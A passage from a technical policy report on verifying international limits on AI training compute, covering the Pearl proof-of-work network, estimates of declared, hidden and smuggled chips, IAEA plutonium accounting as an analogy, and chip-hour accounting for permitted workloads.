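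These measurements do not show that the puzzle fills the chip. An RTX 3090 has 24 GB of memory, so at least 20 GB remained free. The monitoring tools reported that the GPUs were 95 to 100 per cent busy, but NVIDIA's figure is the share of time in which the GPU was running anything at all, so a GPU can be 100 per cent busy while many of its arithmetic units are idle.

### Did 320,000 GPUs do nothing useful?

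The study's best-known result concerns the whole network and appeared in the Tom's Hardware headline *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts*. Neither the GPU count nor the power draw was measured directly.

The more reliable number behind them is the network's total work rate, 24 exahashes per second (EH/s). An exahash is 10¹⁸ hashes, but Pearl's unit evidently measures multiplication work, since no GPU could compute literal hashes at the speeds Pearl miners report. Anyone can estimate the total by counting blocks, as with Bitcoin. At the 800 blocks a day that Basu assumes, an estimate from one day of blocks has a random error of about 3.5 per cent.

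The figure of 320,000 GPUs is this total divided by 75 terahashes per second (TH/s), or 75 × 10¹² hashes per second, which is at the low end of what Basu expects from an RTX 3090. It is the number of RTX 3090s that would produce the total at that rate, not a count of actual cards. The 112 megawatts matches what 320,000 cards would draw at 350 watts each, the RTX 3090's rated power. If the network had consisted entirely of H100s, each running at 500 to 700 TH/s and drawing 700 watts, the same hash rate would have required 34,000 to 48,000 cards and 24 to 34 megawatts.

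The claim that none of this work was useful rests on a larger extrapolation. Basu collected the work rates of 8,012 machines connected to a pool called AlphaPool. The pool supplied about 21 per cent of the network's work, but these machines belonged only to its 15 largest miners. Adding up the ranges in Basu's data gives 0.9 to 1.5 EH/s for these machines, or about 4 to 6 per cent of the network. The pool's data also include each machine's work rate but not what software it was running. Basu assumes that the machines ran alpha-miner or something similar, which is plausible for most of them.

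The same assumption is less safe for the other pools. *Pearl (PRL)* (Philpot, 2026), an overview from the mining company Luxor, describes an official pool that accepts only H100s and H200s and charges a 20 per cent fee. Companies that serve AI models often use such chips, but Basu classed only 289 of the 8,012 workers as H100s or faster. Pearl also offers a plugin that produces proofs during real inference in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. alphamine-tech estimates the overhead at roughly 10 per cent.

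Together AI's discounted service is the clearest possible exception to the claim that the network does "no useful work". It runs a version of Google's Gemma 4 model at more than 25 per cent below the usual price, and the coins are supposed to cover the difference. In the announcement by Arora and colleagues, Weinstein says the service produces coins in parallel with the model's answers. Basu replies that Together AI's own GPUs do the inference separately from the mining network and that the coins only subsidize it. If the same GPUs do both jobs, as Weinstein's description implies, they are part of the network and some of its work is useful. Nobody has published how much work they contribute.

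The miners' incentives still suggest that only a small part of the work was useful. Basu estimates that adding inference would reduce a miner's proofs by 10 to 30 per cent, and many cards were only about breaking even, so a miner without a paying customer would lose money by running a real model. Philpot also concludes that the overwhelming majority of mining had no buyer for its output, but gives no measurement. The evidence supports the claim that the network's work was mostly useless in May and June 2026. It supports the stronger claim that the work was entirely useless only for the mining that Basu ran.

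Rental data give some evidence that the mining took GPUs away from other users. On the rental marketplace vast.ai, the share of cheaper GPUs in use rose from 57 to 94 per cent, and their prices rose by 38 per cent. Prices for data-centre GPUs, the comparison group, rose by 15 per cent over the same period. Basu treats the difference of 23 percentage points between the price rises as Pearl's effect, but people also mined Pearl with data-centre GPUs, so the mining affected both groups.

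### Pearl's response and later changes

Pearl does not appear to have replied publicly to Basu, but its designers had already made the main factual point. In the 2026 algorithms symposium version of their paper, Komargodski and Weinstein again write that the prover may choose the task and that it need not come from any particular distribution. The disagreement is mostly about marketing that describes useful work as something the network already does. blocmates' *Nockchain vs. Pearl* (2026), a comparison on a cryptocurrency site, mentions plans for a marketplace where customers could buy computation from miners. Basu responds to such plans by pointing out that the miners are using the electricity now.

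The network has changed at least twice since the study. In June an update extended the proofs to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each word. Proofs for ordinary models stayed valid, according to Lord of Pearls' *PEARL's MoE Hard Fork Explained* (2026), a promotional article from a site that trades the coin. Miners could therefore keep running their old programs. A later update, at block 99,000, changed the algorithm and made the old programs' shares invalid. Kryptex's notice to miners, *Update your miner*, does not explain the change, so some details of Basu's description of the checker may be out of date. Mining continued, and Kryptex's *PRL Mining-Pool* lists block 151,075 on 1 December 2026.

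### From work rate to hardware

Basu also used the workers' rates to guess which GPUs they had. The table lists these guesses and how many cards it would take to produce the network's 24 EH/s using only one class.

| Rate (TH/s) | GPUs in this class | Workers | Cards needed for 24 EH/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | Older Volta-generation cards | 32 | More than 1.2 million |
| 20–75 | RTX 3060 to 3070 | 2,029 | 320,000 to 1.2 million |
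| 75–120 | RTX 3090, A100 | 2,837 | 200,000 to 320,000 |
| 120–180 | RTX 4080, 5070 Ti | 1,379 | 133,000 to 200,000 |
| 180–300 | RTX 4090, 5080 | 947 | 80,000 to 133,000 |
| 300–500 | RTX 5090 | 486 | 48,000 to 80,000 |
| 500–700 | H100 | 249 | 34,000 to 48,000 |
| Over 700 | H200, B200 | 40 | Fewer than 34,000 |

If the rest of the network resembled these workers, it would have had roughly 130,000 to 220,000 machines, fewer than the headline suggests. This estimate depends on treating a few large miners as typical.

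The guesses for individual machines are even less certain. The RTX 3090 and the A100 are in the same class, though the A100 is a data-centre chip with more memory and much faster connections to other chips. A pool may also count a machine with several GPUs as one worker, so 600 TH/s could mean one H100 or eight RTX 3090s. The method would also misclassify Basu's own MI300X. It was 3.2 times as fast as alpha-miner on an RTX 3090, which would place it between 240 and 390 TH/s, among the RTX 4090s, 5080s and 5090s. Those cards have at most 32 GB of memory, while the MI300X has 192 GB.

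A GPU's work rate also depends on its settings, its temperature and whatever else it is running. Basu notes that an underclocked RTX 4090 looks just like an RTX 5080. A card that could reach 300 TH/s but delivers only 180 may have up to 40 per cent of its capacity free, and its proofs would look the same as those from a slower card working at full speed. A work rate therefore cannot replace hardware binding or an independent count of the chips.

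Pearl also suggests an exception to the earlier expectation that a machine good at matrix puzzles will usually be good at AI. Mike San Miguel, a GPU sales specialist whom Philpot quotes, sees Pearl as a natural use for GPUs that lack the fast networking needed for large-scale training. Such machines can make proofs at full speed but would contribute little to a large hidden run. Without hardware binding, a verifier would therefore have to count them like the puzzle-only machines described earlier.

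### The choice of matrices

On Pearl, useless work disappoints investors but does not weaken the network's security. Who chooses the matrices matters much more for an AI agreement than for Pearl.

If the prover chooses the computations, a forbidden training run could earn valid proofs. Arora and colleagues list the backward passes of training among the computations that earn coins. A backward pass calculates how to change a model's weights, which is necessary for training but not for answering questions. Based on the overheads that Komargodski and Weinstein measured, a training run that earned proofs would keep between 74 and 93 per cent of its normal speed. In the example of 100,000 chips with proofs for 95 per cent of their time, the proven work could then include 2.2 to 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations of forbidden training in 90 days, compared with at most 1.6 × 10²⁵ in the unproven 5 per cent.

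Pearl currently works only with integers, which limits this risk somewhat because most large training runs are not integer-only. But blocmates reports that Pearl's designers plan a floating-point version, so a verifier should not rely on this limitation.

The verifier could instead choose random matrices, sending a short starting value from which both sides generate them. It would then know which matrices the prover was multiplying and would need no statistical test. These multiplications could not include a training run, and if they used the chips' full capacity, the prover could not do any training alongside them.

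However, the prover would have no use for the result, and the lost time would be expensive. According to Basu, the cheapest offer for an H100 on vast.ai on 31 May 2026 was $1.47 an hour, and the median was $4.18. At those prices, 90 days on 100,000 H100s would be worth about $320 million to $900 million. Asking for random work only a tenth of the time would cut the cost by nine tenths but, like any occasional challenge, would leave the rest of the chips' capacity unaccounted for.

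The verifier could avoid this dilemma by choosing a task that is both useful and permitted. In 2019 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, suggested that mining could benefit society if someone found an efficient proof for work such as that of Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. Komargodski and Weinstein quote this suggestion and his view that useful proofs of work were "probably not feasible".

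Felix Hoffmann explored the difficulty in *Challenges of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2022). As Basu summarizes the argument, tasks that are easy to verify are typically not useful, and useful tasks are hard to verify efficiently. Hash puzzles can be generated without limit at any difficulty, and checking a solution takes one hash. The work needed to simulate a protein varies, and the surest way to check the result may be to rerun the simulation. A later survey by Dikshit and colleagues covered more than 50 designs and also concluded that proofs of useful work are less useful than people had expected.

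Matrix multiplication is a partial exception to Hoffmann's argument, because it is common in valuable work and takes fairly little compute to check. But its value depends on which matrices are multiplied and how the result is used, and the proof covers neither. The same multiplication could be part of medical research, a forbidden training run or a miner's random search. The conflict between usefulness and verifiability therefore still applies to the purpose of the work, which is what an AI agreement restricts.

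Basu's remaining proposals for Pearl add information or incentives from outside the proof. Miners could process matrices that paying customers submit, use secure hardware to certify where the matrices came from, or work with data that a model's developer has signed. The network could also pay more for customers' work. These measures could show that someone wanted the result, but an AI verifier would still have to find out whether the customer was training a forbidden model.

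## Estimates of how much compute an actor has

Nobody has a list of the GPUs that Pearl's miners own, whereas an AI verifier starts with the prover's declaration. Before subtracting the proven work, the verifier must still estimate how much the declared chips can do in practice and how much other hardware the prover could use. Careful measurement might narrow the first estimate to within a few per cent, but published estimates of the second often have an upper limit several times the lower one.

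### Counting the declared chips

Accelerators are separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors can compare the prover's list with the chips in the racks. They can check a random sample instead of opening every server. If 1 per cent of the entries on a list of 100,000 chips are false, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false entry. If only 0.1 per cent are false, inspectors need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance.

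Sampling from the list shows whether a listed chip is missing or the wrong model, but it can't reveal a chip that the prover left off. Inspectors therefore also have to pick places in the building at random and check whether the chips there are on the list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* takes a similar distinction from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that a state's declaration is both correct and complete.

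The model of chip can matter more than the count. NVIDIA's H20, which was designed to comply with US export controls on China, has a rated speed of 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about a seventh of an H100's. If a prover declared its H100s as H20s, the number of chips would be right but their capacity would be understated about sevenfold. The manufacturer's data sheet may also be unreliable, since the manufacturer could be helping a prover from its own country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests comparing the declared chips with known reference chips, or taking a few apart and scanning their layers.

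The verifier also needs to know how many hours the chips were running. Electricity meters on each server could record this, with cameras and tamper-evident covers to protect the meters. The same paper borrows two IAEA practices to protect the prover's secrets. Inspectors would read the meters on site under the prover's supervision, and the prover could inspect a random sample of the meters to check that they only measure electricity use.

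### Rated and deliverable throughput

A chip's output per hour is harder to establish than the number of hours it runs. Utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the workload, hardware and software. It should vary much less for a single fixed puzzle, but it will still vary somewhat.

Heat is one reason it is hard to estimate precisely how much compute an actor has. A chip's arithmetic speed rises in proportion to its clock speed, but its power use rises faster, so the cooling system limits how fast it can run. While training its Llama 3 models, Meta saw throughput vary by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. This variation is several times the 0.3 per cent error that would be tolerable in the example cluster under a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. A prover with better cooling than the verifier assumed would have faster chips than estimated at all times of day.

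Faults also reduce output, but how much depends on the work. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. GPU problems caused about 59 per cent of them. The chips trained in step, so one fault could stop them all, and Meta achieved an effective training time of just over 90 per cent. Each chip runs a puzzle separately, so a fault would stop only the chip where it occurred. If each of the roughly 250 GPU faults had disabled one chip for a week, Meta would have lost only 0.2 per cent of its chip-hours. An honest prover should therefore come much closer to full capacity on puzzles than on a large training run.

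Data sheets can be misleading by much larger margins. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rated several chips once from measurements and once from the manufacturers' specifications. The two ratings differed by about 10 per cent for NVIDIA's H200, 31 per cent for Huawei's Ascend 910B and 74 per cent for AMD's MI300X. The researchers work for a company developing a metering system, and they acknowledge that nobody can reproduce the measured ratings from the data sheets. Their site had only ten servers, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

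The Chinese company Alibaba had a similar experience with a chip it calls XPU-A, whose manufacturer it does not name. On paper, XPU-A has 37 per cent more arithmetic throughput than the H20, 30 per cent more memory bandwidth and twice the memory. But when Alibaba first used it for generative AI, it was only 80 per cent as fast as the H20, because the standard software did not suit the hardware. Alibaba's engineers then rewrote parts of the software and improved performance by up to 43 per cent. A verifier that took the original speed as the chip's maximum would have missed up to 30 per cent of its capacity.

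### Idle chips in a large fleet

Alibaba also provides the best public data on how much of a large fleet is idle. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) analyses six months of records from 155,410 of Alibaba's GPUs, which 81 departments used for training, development and inference. The records exclude the initial training of the company's largest models, which usually runs on dedicated clusters.

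High-priority jobs claimed 68 per cent of the fleet's GPU capacity. Alibaba also runs cheaper, low-priority jobs that it can stop at short notice, and these raised the total to 93 per cent. The remaining 7 per cent is about 11,000 GPUs.

Much of this idle capacity is hard to use. A job may need eight GPUs in the same server when only six are free, or the server may have no CPU cores left. About 9,000 idle GPUs, 28 per cent of those idle at the time, were unusable for jobs that needed eight GPUs and 128 CPU cores. Large jobs often also need their GPUs on the same network switch. The fleet had room for 32 jobs of 128 H20s each, but only 17 if each job had to stay on one switch. For A100s, this requirement reduced the number from eight to zero.

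A work proof has none of these requirements if the puzzle runs on one GPU at a time. An operator could therefore run puzzles as the lowest-priority job on any GPU that would otherwise be idle. On Alibaba's system, stopping a low-priority job takes 13 seconds on average and less than 48 seconds in 95 per cent of cases, so the puzzles would hardly delay other users. Scattered GPUs are also less useful for a large hidden training run. Communication between GPUs was 27 per cent faster when they shared a switch, although a training run could still use several switches.

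However, many GPUs that Alibaba counts as allocated were doing very little. For jobs answering users' requests, the median utilisation of the GPU's processors was only 6 per cent. Generative models filled 94 per cent of the memory but used 5 per cent of the processors' capacity, so these GPUs had plenty of spare processing capacity but almost no memory for a second model.

Smaller clusters show the same pattern. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) reports that half of the jobs on a university cluster with 319 GPUs used less than 5 per cent of the processors' capacity on average. *DeepShare* (2026) found average compute utilisation of 19.8 per cent over a week on another university cluster, even though jobs were queued. Monthly quotas kept users from starting new jobs while GPUs were free.

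Given these figures, a verifier that treated rated capacity as normal output would conclude that most of the clusters' capacity was spare, even if their owners had never broken a rule. Continuous puzzles could use some of that capacity, but the verifier would still have to estimate how much compute the declared workloads need.

### Capacity estimates that are too high or too low

Suppose heat and faults limit the example cluster to between 92 and 97 per cent of its rated output, and the verifier can't determine the exact figure. As with an uncertain puzzle rate, an estimate that is too high makes an honest prover look suspicious, while one that is too low leaves some spare capacity undetected. The table shows how much compute these errors amount to over 90 days, in FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation.

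| Capacity that the verifier assumes | Apparent gap for an honest prover that can deliver only 92% | Hidden capacity for a prover that can deliver 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | None |
| 94.5% | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 92% | None | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

The two gaps always add up to the width of the range, so choosing a different number within it only moves error from one gap to the other. To reduce the total, the verifier has to narrow the range, for example by recording temperatures and clock speeds, checking fault reports, and testing a sample of the declared chips on site.

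*Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses the same problem for ordinary AI workloads. It recommends assuming the best efficiency that operators achieve in practice, and helping honest provers who fall short to reach it. This could mean giving technology to a rival, but the rival might pay for it out of the savings. If a gap remains, the verifier could ask for an explanation, then inspect the suspicious site more closely. In an extreme case, it could demand that the prover switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation.

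### Chips that nobody has declared

The verifier has no list of undeclared hardware, so sales records are a natural place to start. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who has bought the world's leading AI chips from company accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports. In the version that Koopmanschap and Barten used, Epoch AI had traced most of 20.2 million chips to their owners. It had matched only 15 per cent of the chips, about 3 million, to specific facilities, but it had looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They use this figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

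This limit is very rough. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated both the total and the share of unnamed owners by about a million H100-equivalents (computing power expressed as a number of NVIDIA H100s). The error was as large as the whole amount that Koopmanschap and Barten think is missing. Epoch AI put it at about 5 per cent of the total, so the "20.2 million chips" are probably also H100-equivalents rather than physical chips.

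Ownership records also don't show where the chips are or who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of their compute from cloud companies. The records are usually based on manufacturers' revenue, and a manufacturer can record a chip as sold when it reaches a server assembler, weeks or months before it starts running in a data centre.

The estimates also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA alone to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the entire stock in Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore need a new inventory.

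### Finding hidden sites

If sales records can't account for every chip, inspectors can look for the buildings that house them. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of sites of different sizes with how much training each site could do in 90 days, again at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Power for the chips and servers | What is visible from outside | Training in 90 days (FLOP) |
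|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for a building of this size | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 3.1 × 10²³ |

Satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 MW. The evidence comes mainly from an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample. It missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four, with capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold depends on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

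A site just below the threshold could exceed a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, but it would need almost ten months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Satellite searches can therefore help enforce the looser limits, though they are nearly useless for the strictest ones.

The 10 MW figure also assumes that the owner isn't hiding the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Electricity records might help find them, because AI chips draw power steadily day and night, but many other sites do too. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, with 70 per cent confidence. The US government has counted 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some of which use up to 500 MW.

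All these estimates cover only AI accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out the gaming GPUs and ordinary processors that a verifier without hardware binding would also have to count.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can disappear from official records. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90 per cent confidence interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total.

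Epoch AI reached this number in two ways. First, it added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undiscovered cases. The adjustment for undiscovered cases matters more, because Epoch AI considers it plausible that investigators have found anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent of the smuggling. Second, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by their typical sales. The number of sellers is also uncertain, with a range of 38 to 150 for 2024.

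The table compares the results with two earlier estimates. One is by the think tank CNAS (2025). An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk made the other by extending the CNAS estimate into 2025, and Epoch AI quotes it.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk analyst | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
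| Epoch AI, from diversion cases | To end of 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale in China | To end of 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk's estimate starts from the one by CNAS and Epoch AI's resale method also borrows from CNAS. Trade records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, also found signs of diversion in six months of government records and considers its count almost certainly too low.

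Sales records and physical counts can differ. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, but NVIDIA found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did. A verifier would still have a serious gap in its count, wherever the GPUs were.

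### Domestic production and China's total

Export records don't cover chips that a country makes itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. TrendForce describes a projection of two million chips under highly optimistic assumptions. Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of NVIDIA's in Epoch AI's central estimate, and 6 per cent at the extremes of the confidence intervals.

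A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, limits Huawei's production, so Epoch AI based its estimate on the memory supply. It expects half of the chips to use slower memory instead, and most of the others to use memory from imported stockpiles or new Chinese production. It attributes about 80,000 chips to memory smuggled in 2026. An inspector could try to check these quantities at a few memory and chip factories.

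Even a small error would be significant. If inspectors missed 5 per cent of Huawei's output, they would overlook 44,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training in 90 days.

Analysts can also work backwards from how much AI a country uses. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents for its AI services and model training. If the chips are busy only 20 per cent of the time, the total rises to 2.8 million. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies a total of about 2 million, which falls between the two. But analysts can't use this method to tell idle chips from chips doing hidden work, which the verifier needs to do.

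### Tracking chips

Finding chips is much easier if someone has tracked them since they left the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible because so few companies can make the necessary parts. Three firms make high-bandwidth memory, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If inspectors tracked every new chip from production to installation, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. The chips sold before then would remain the main problem.

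Governments have started to ask for some tracking of AI chips. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of NVIDIA chips. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require permits for exporting or transshipping AI chips of American origin. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring location verification on exported advanced chips. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced optional software for customers to monitor their GPUs, including their location.

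Location checks can use response times, like the timing tests described earlier. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs the answer with its secret key. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away along the cable. Each millisecond of network or processing delay adds 100 km to this limit. The method may show which country a chip is in, but usually not which building. It cannot locate a chip that is switched off or disconnected, or an older chip without a secure key.

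### What nuclear inspectors do with missing material

Nuclear inspectors have worked with accounts of this kind for decades. The IAEA checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. A plant that handles plutonium has to keep a balance for each period:

material unaccounted for = starting inventory + additions − removals − final inventory

With perfect measurements and no losses, the result would be zero. Real measurements have errors, so inspectors check whether the result is larger than those errors could produce. They also take their own measurements, since an operator could falsify the records to make them balance.

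The IAEA wants to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, roughly the amount someone might need to make a bomb, allowing for waste during manufacture. This is fairly easy at a power station, because the plutonium stays inside fuel assemblies that inspectors can count. But a reprocessing plant dissolves used fuel in acid, and the plutonium then moves through pipes and tanks as a liquid.

The IAEA's benchmark for the accuracy of a material balance at a reprocessing plant is 1 per cent of the material processed. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, which would yield about 8 tonnes of plutonium. One per cent of this is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure. If 80 kg is one standard error, a loss would have to reach about 264 kg, or 33 bombs' worth, for an annual balance with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting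 it. Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised this objection to IAEA safeguards in 1990.

Verifying the strictest AI limits would require similar precision. Eight kilograms is 0.1 per cent of Rokkasho's annual plutonium output, and 10²⁴ FLOP is 0.08 per cent of what the example cluster could do in a year. If the verifier knew the cluster's capacity with a standard error of 1 per cent, the same statistical test would reliably detect only gaps of at least about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 40 times the limit.

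Honestly run plants can have large discrepancies. In 2003 Japan reported that its smaller Tokai plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977, about 3 per cent of the total. Officials later attributed most of the difference to plutonium left in waste, radioactive decay and errors in the original estimates, which reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kg.

Defenders of the IAEA's system reply that it uses other safeguards besides the balance. Inspectors seal containers, install cameras and radiation detectors, and monitor the liquid in the tanks. These measures make it difficult for a thief to move plutonium out of the plant, even when the accounts are imprecise. Inspectors can also draw up balances every month instead of once a year, which makes a sudden large theft easier to detect, although a slow one could still stay within the measurement errors.

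An accident at Britain's THORP reprocessing plant supports both sides. A broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 160 kg of plutonium for months before the operator discovered it in 2005. The plant's accounts were too imprecise to reveal the loss quickly. But all the plutonium was still inside a sealed concrete cell, so nobody had stolen it.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Chips can be counted exactly, like fuel assemblies at a power station, whereas plutonium in a pipe is harder to quantify. The uncertainty in an estimate of compute comes from how fast each chip works and how long it was idle.

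An honest plutonium plant should also have a balance near zero, with errors in both directions, whereas an honest data centre will nearly always have a positive balance, because chips break down, wait for data and have no jobs at night. The verifier therefore has to know how much idleness is normal before it can treat a gap larger than the measurement error as suspicious. Alibaba's figures suggest that normal idleness can be a large share of capacity.

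*Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that when nuclear inspectors at the IAEA get ambiguous results, they often repeat the physical inventory, which is slow and expensive. A verifier of AI hardware can recount the chips, but it can't measure what they did last month unless something recorded it at the time.

Cameras and seals are also less useful for monitoring computation than for monitoring plutonium. A hidden training run produces a file, which can leave over a cable or stay and run on the same chips, so nobody has to carry anything out of the building. The network taps described earlier would be the closest equivalent to guarding the exits of a plutonium plant, but they would not stop the owner from using the model inside the building.

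The amount of compute that matters can also fall, because better training methods keep reducing how much is needed for a given level of AI capability. Eight kilograms of plutonium, by contrast, will be as useful for a bomb in ten years as it is today. An AI agreement might have to lower its compute limits as training methods improve, and the verifier would then need more precise capacity estimates and would have to find smaller hidden sites.

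The IAEA's methods carry over best to chips that are switched off. Inspectors can disconnect a rack, seal it and count it as they would a fuel assembly, which reduces its capacity to zero. If Alibaba could do this with the 7 per cent of its GPUs that had no job, a verifier could exclude about 11,000 GPUs from the calculation without estimating how fast they could run.

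## Accounting for permitted work and checking its purpose

The other 93 per cent of Alibaba's GPUs had jobs to run. Inspectors cannot seal a chip that is serving users, and the chip cannot spend all its time on puzzles without making those users wait. Proofs of work can therefore cover a cluster's idle time, but the verifier needs other evidence about the rest.

Useful-work proofs could cover more of the hardware's compute, since a permitted job would produce them as it ran. But Pearl's proofs do not show what a multiplication was for. The verifier still has to determine how much computation the declared jobs needed, whether they were really the jobs the prover described, and whether the agreement allows them.

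### Chip-hours and utilisation

Under compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and lets the verifier check the entries. The operator then argues, as Scher and Thiergart put it, that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. This requires a way to convert each job into chip-hours. Mauricio Baker and his co-authors give a formula for this in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*:

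chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (theoretical operations per hour × utilisation)

Suppose a prover declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations on chips like those in the example cluster, each with a peak of 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The run takes 6.9 million chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation and 5.6 million at 50 per cent.

The verifier can calculate the number of operations fairly accurately from the size of the model and the amount of training data. It can also run part of the job with software that counts them. Utilisation is much harder to estimate. If the verifier assumes 40 per cent but the prover reached 50, the register will show 1.4 million more chip-hours than the run used. In that time, the same chips could perform another 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter as many as in the declared run. If the verifier assumes 50 per cent but an honest prover reached only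 40, the same number of legitimate chip-hours will look suspicious.

Baker and colleagues note that operators commonly reach about 50 per cent utilisation in training. Even a perfect program could therefore at most halve the chip-hours, which at least limits the error.

The formula works less well for services that answer users, because their chips often wait for requests. Suppose a service uses 6 per cent of its chips' arithmetic capacity, while the verifier believes a good operator could use 30 per cent. The formula then accounts for only a fifth of the chip-hours, and much of the other four fifths is spare arithmetic capacity.

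The table shows what the accounts might look like for the example cluster, whose 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. The shares and errors are assumptions. The last column shows how much hidden training would fit within each error at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Use of the chips | Share of time | Chip-hours | Possible overstatement | Hidden training that would fit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
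| Answering users | 60% | 130 million | 5% | 9.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Declared training | 33% | 71 million | 10% | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Puzzles on otherwise idle chips | 7% | 15 million | 1% | 2.2 × 10²³ |

The three errors add up to 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Without the puzzles, the idle chips would add another 2.2 × 10²⁵, so the puzzles cut the total gap roughly in half. Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from the permitted jobs, and a better puzzle would not reduce that part. The 10 per cent error for training is also optimistic, since assuming 40 per cent utilisation when the true figure is 50 overstates the chip-hours by a quarter.

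### Operations that a chip repeats

Training programs often calculate the same numbers twice. Each training step begins with a forward pass, which runs data through the model, and a backward pass then uses the intermediate results. Storing them all takes a lot of memory and fetching them takes time, so many programs discard some of them and calculate them again. Engineers therefore distinguish between model operations, which include each necessary calculation once, and hardware operations, which also include the repeats.

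Suppose a prover declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because of recomputation. If the chips performed them at 40 per cent of their peak rate, the run took 10.4 million chip-hours, not 6.9 million. A verifier that knows only the declared figure will find 3.5 million unexplained chip-hours at an honest data centre. Before accepting recomputation as the explanation, the verifier has to check that the chips did repeat the operations, because they could instead have used those 5 × 10²⁴ operations for other work.

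A backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass, so repeating every forward pass once adds about a third to the total. A prover that claimed an increase of half would have to explain the remaining operations.

The agreement must also specify which figure its limit refers to. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier) warns that technical ambiguities in how compute is counted create loopholes in laws that rely on compute thresholds.

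Baker and colleagues suggest limiting recomputation. The verifier would estimate hardware operations from the chips' power use and allow the prover a fixed number of them for each model operation. The strictest limit, one hardware operation per model operation, would forbid recomputation and make training considerably less efficient. Inference would lose nothing, because it has no backward pass and normally repeats no operations. The verifier would still need to know how much energy each operation uses, which varied by a factor of two in the measurements by Kimpson and colleagues.

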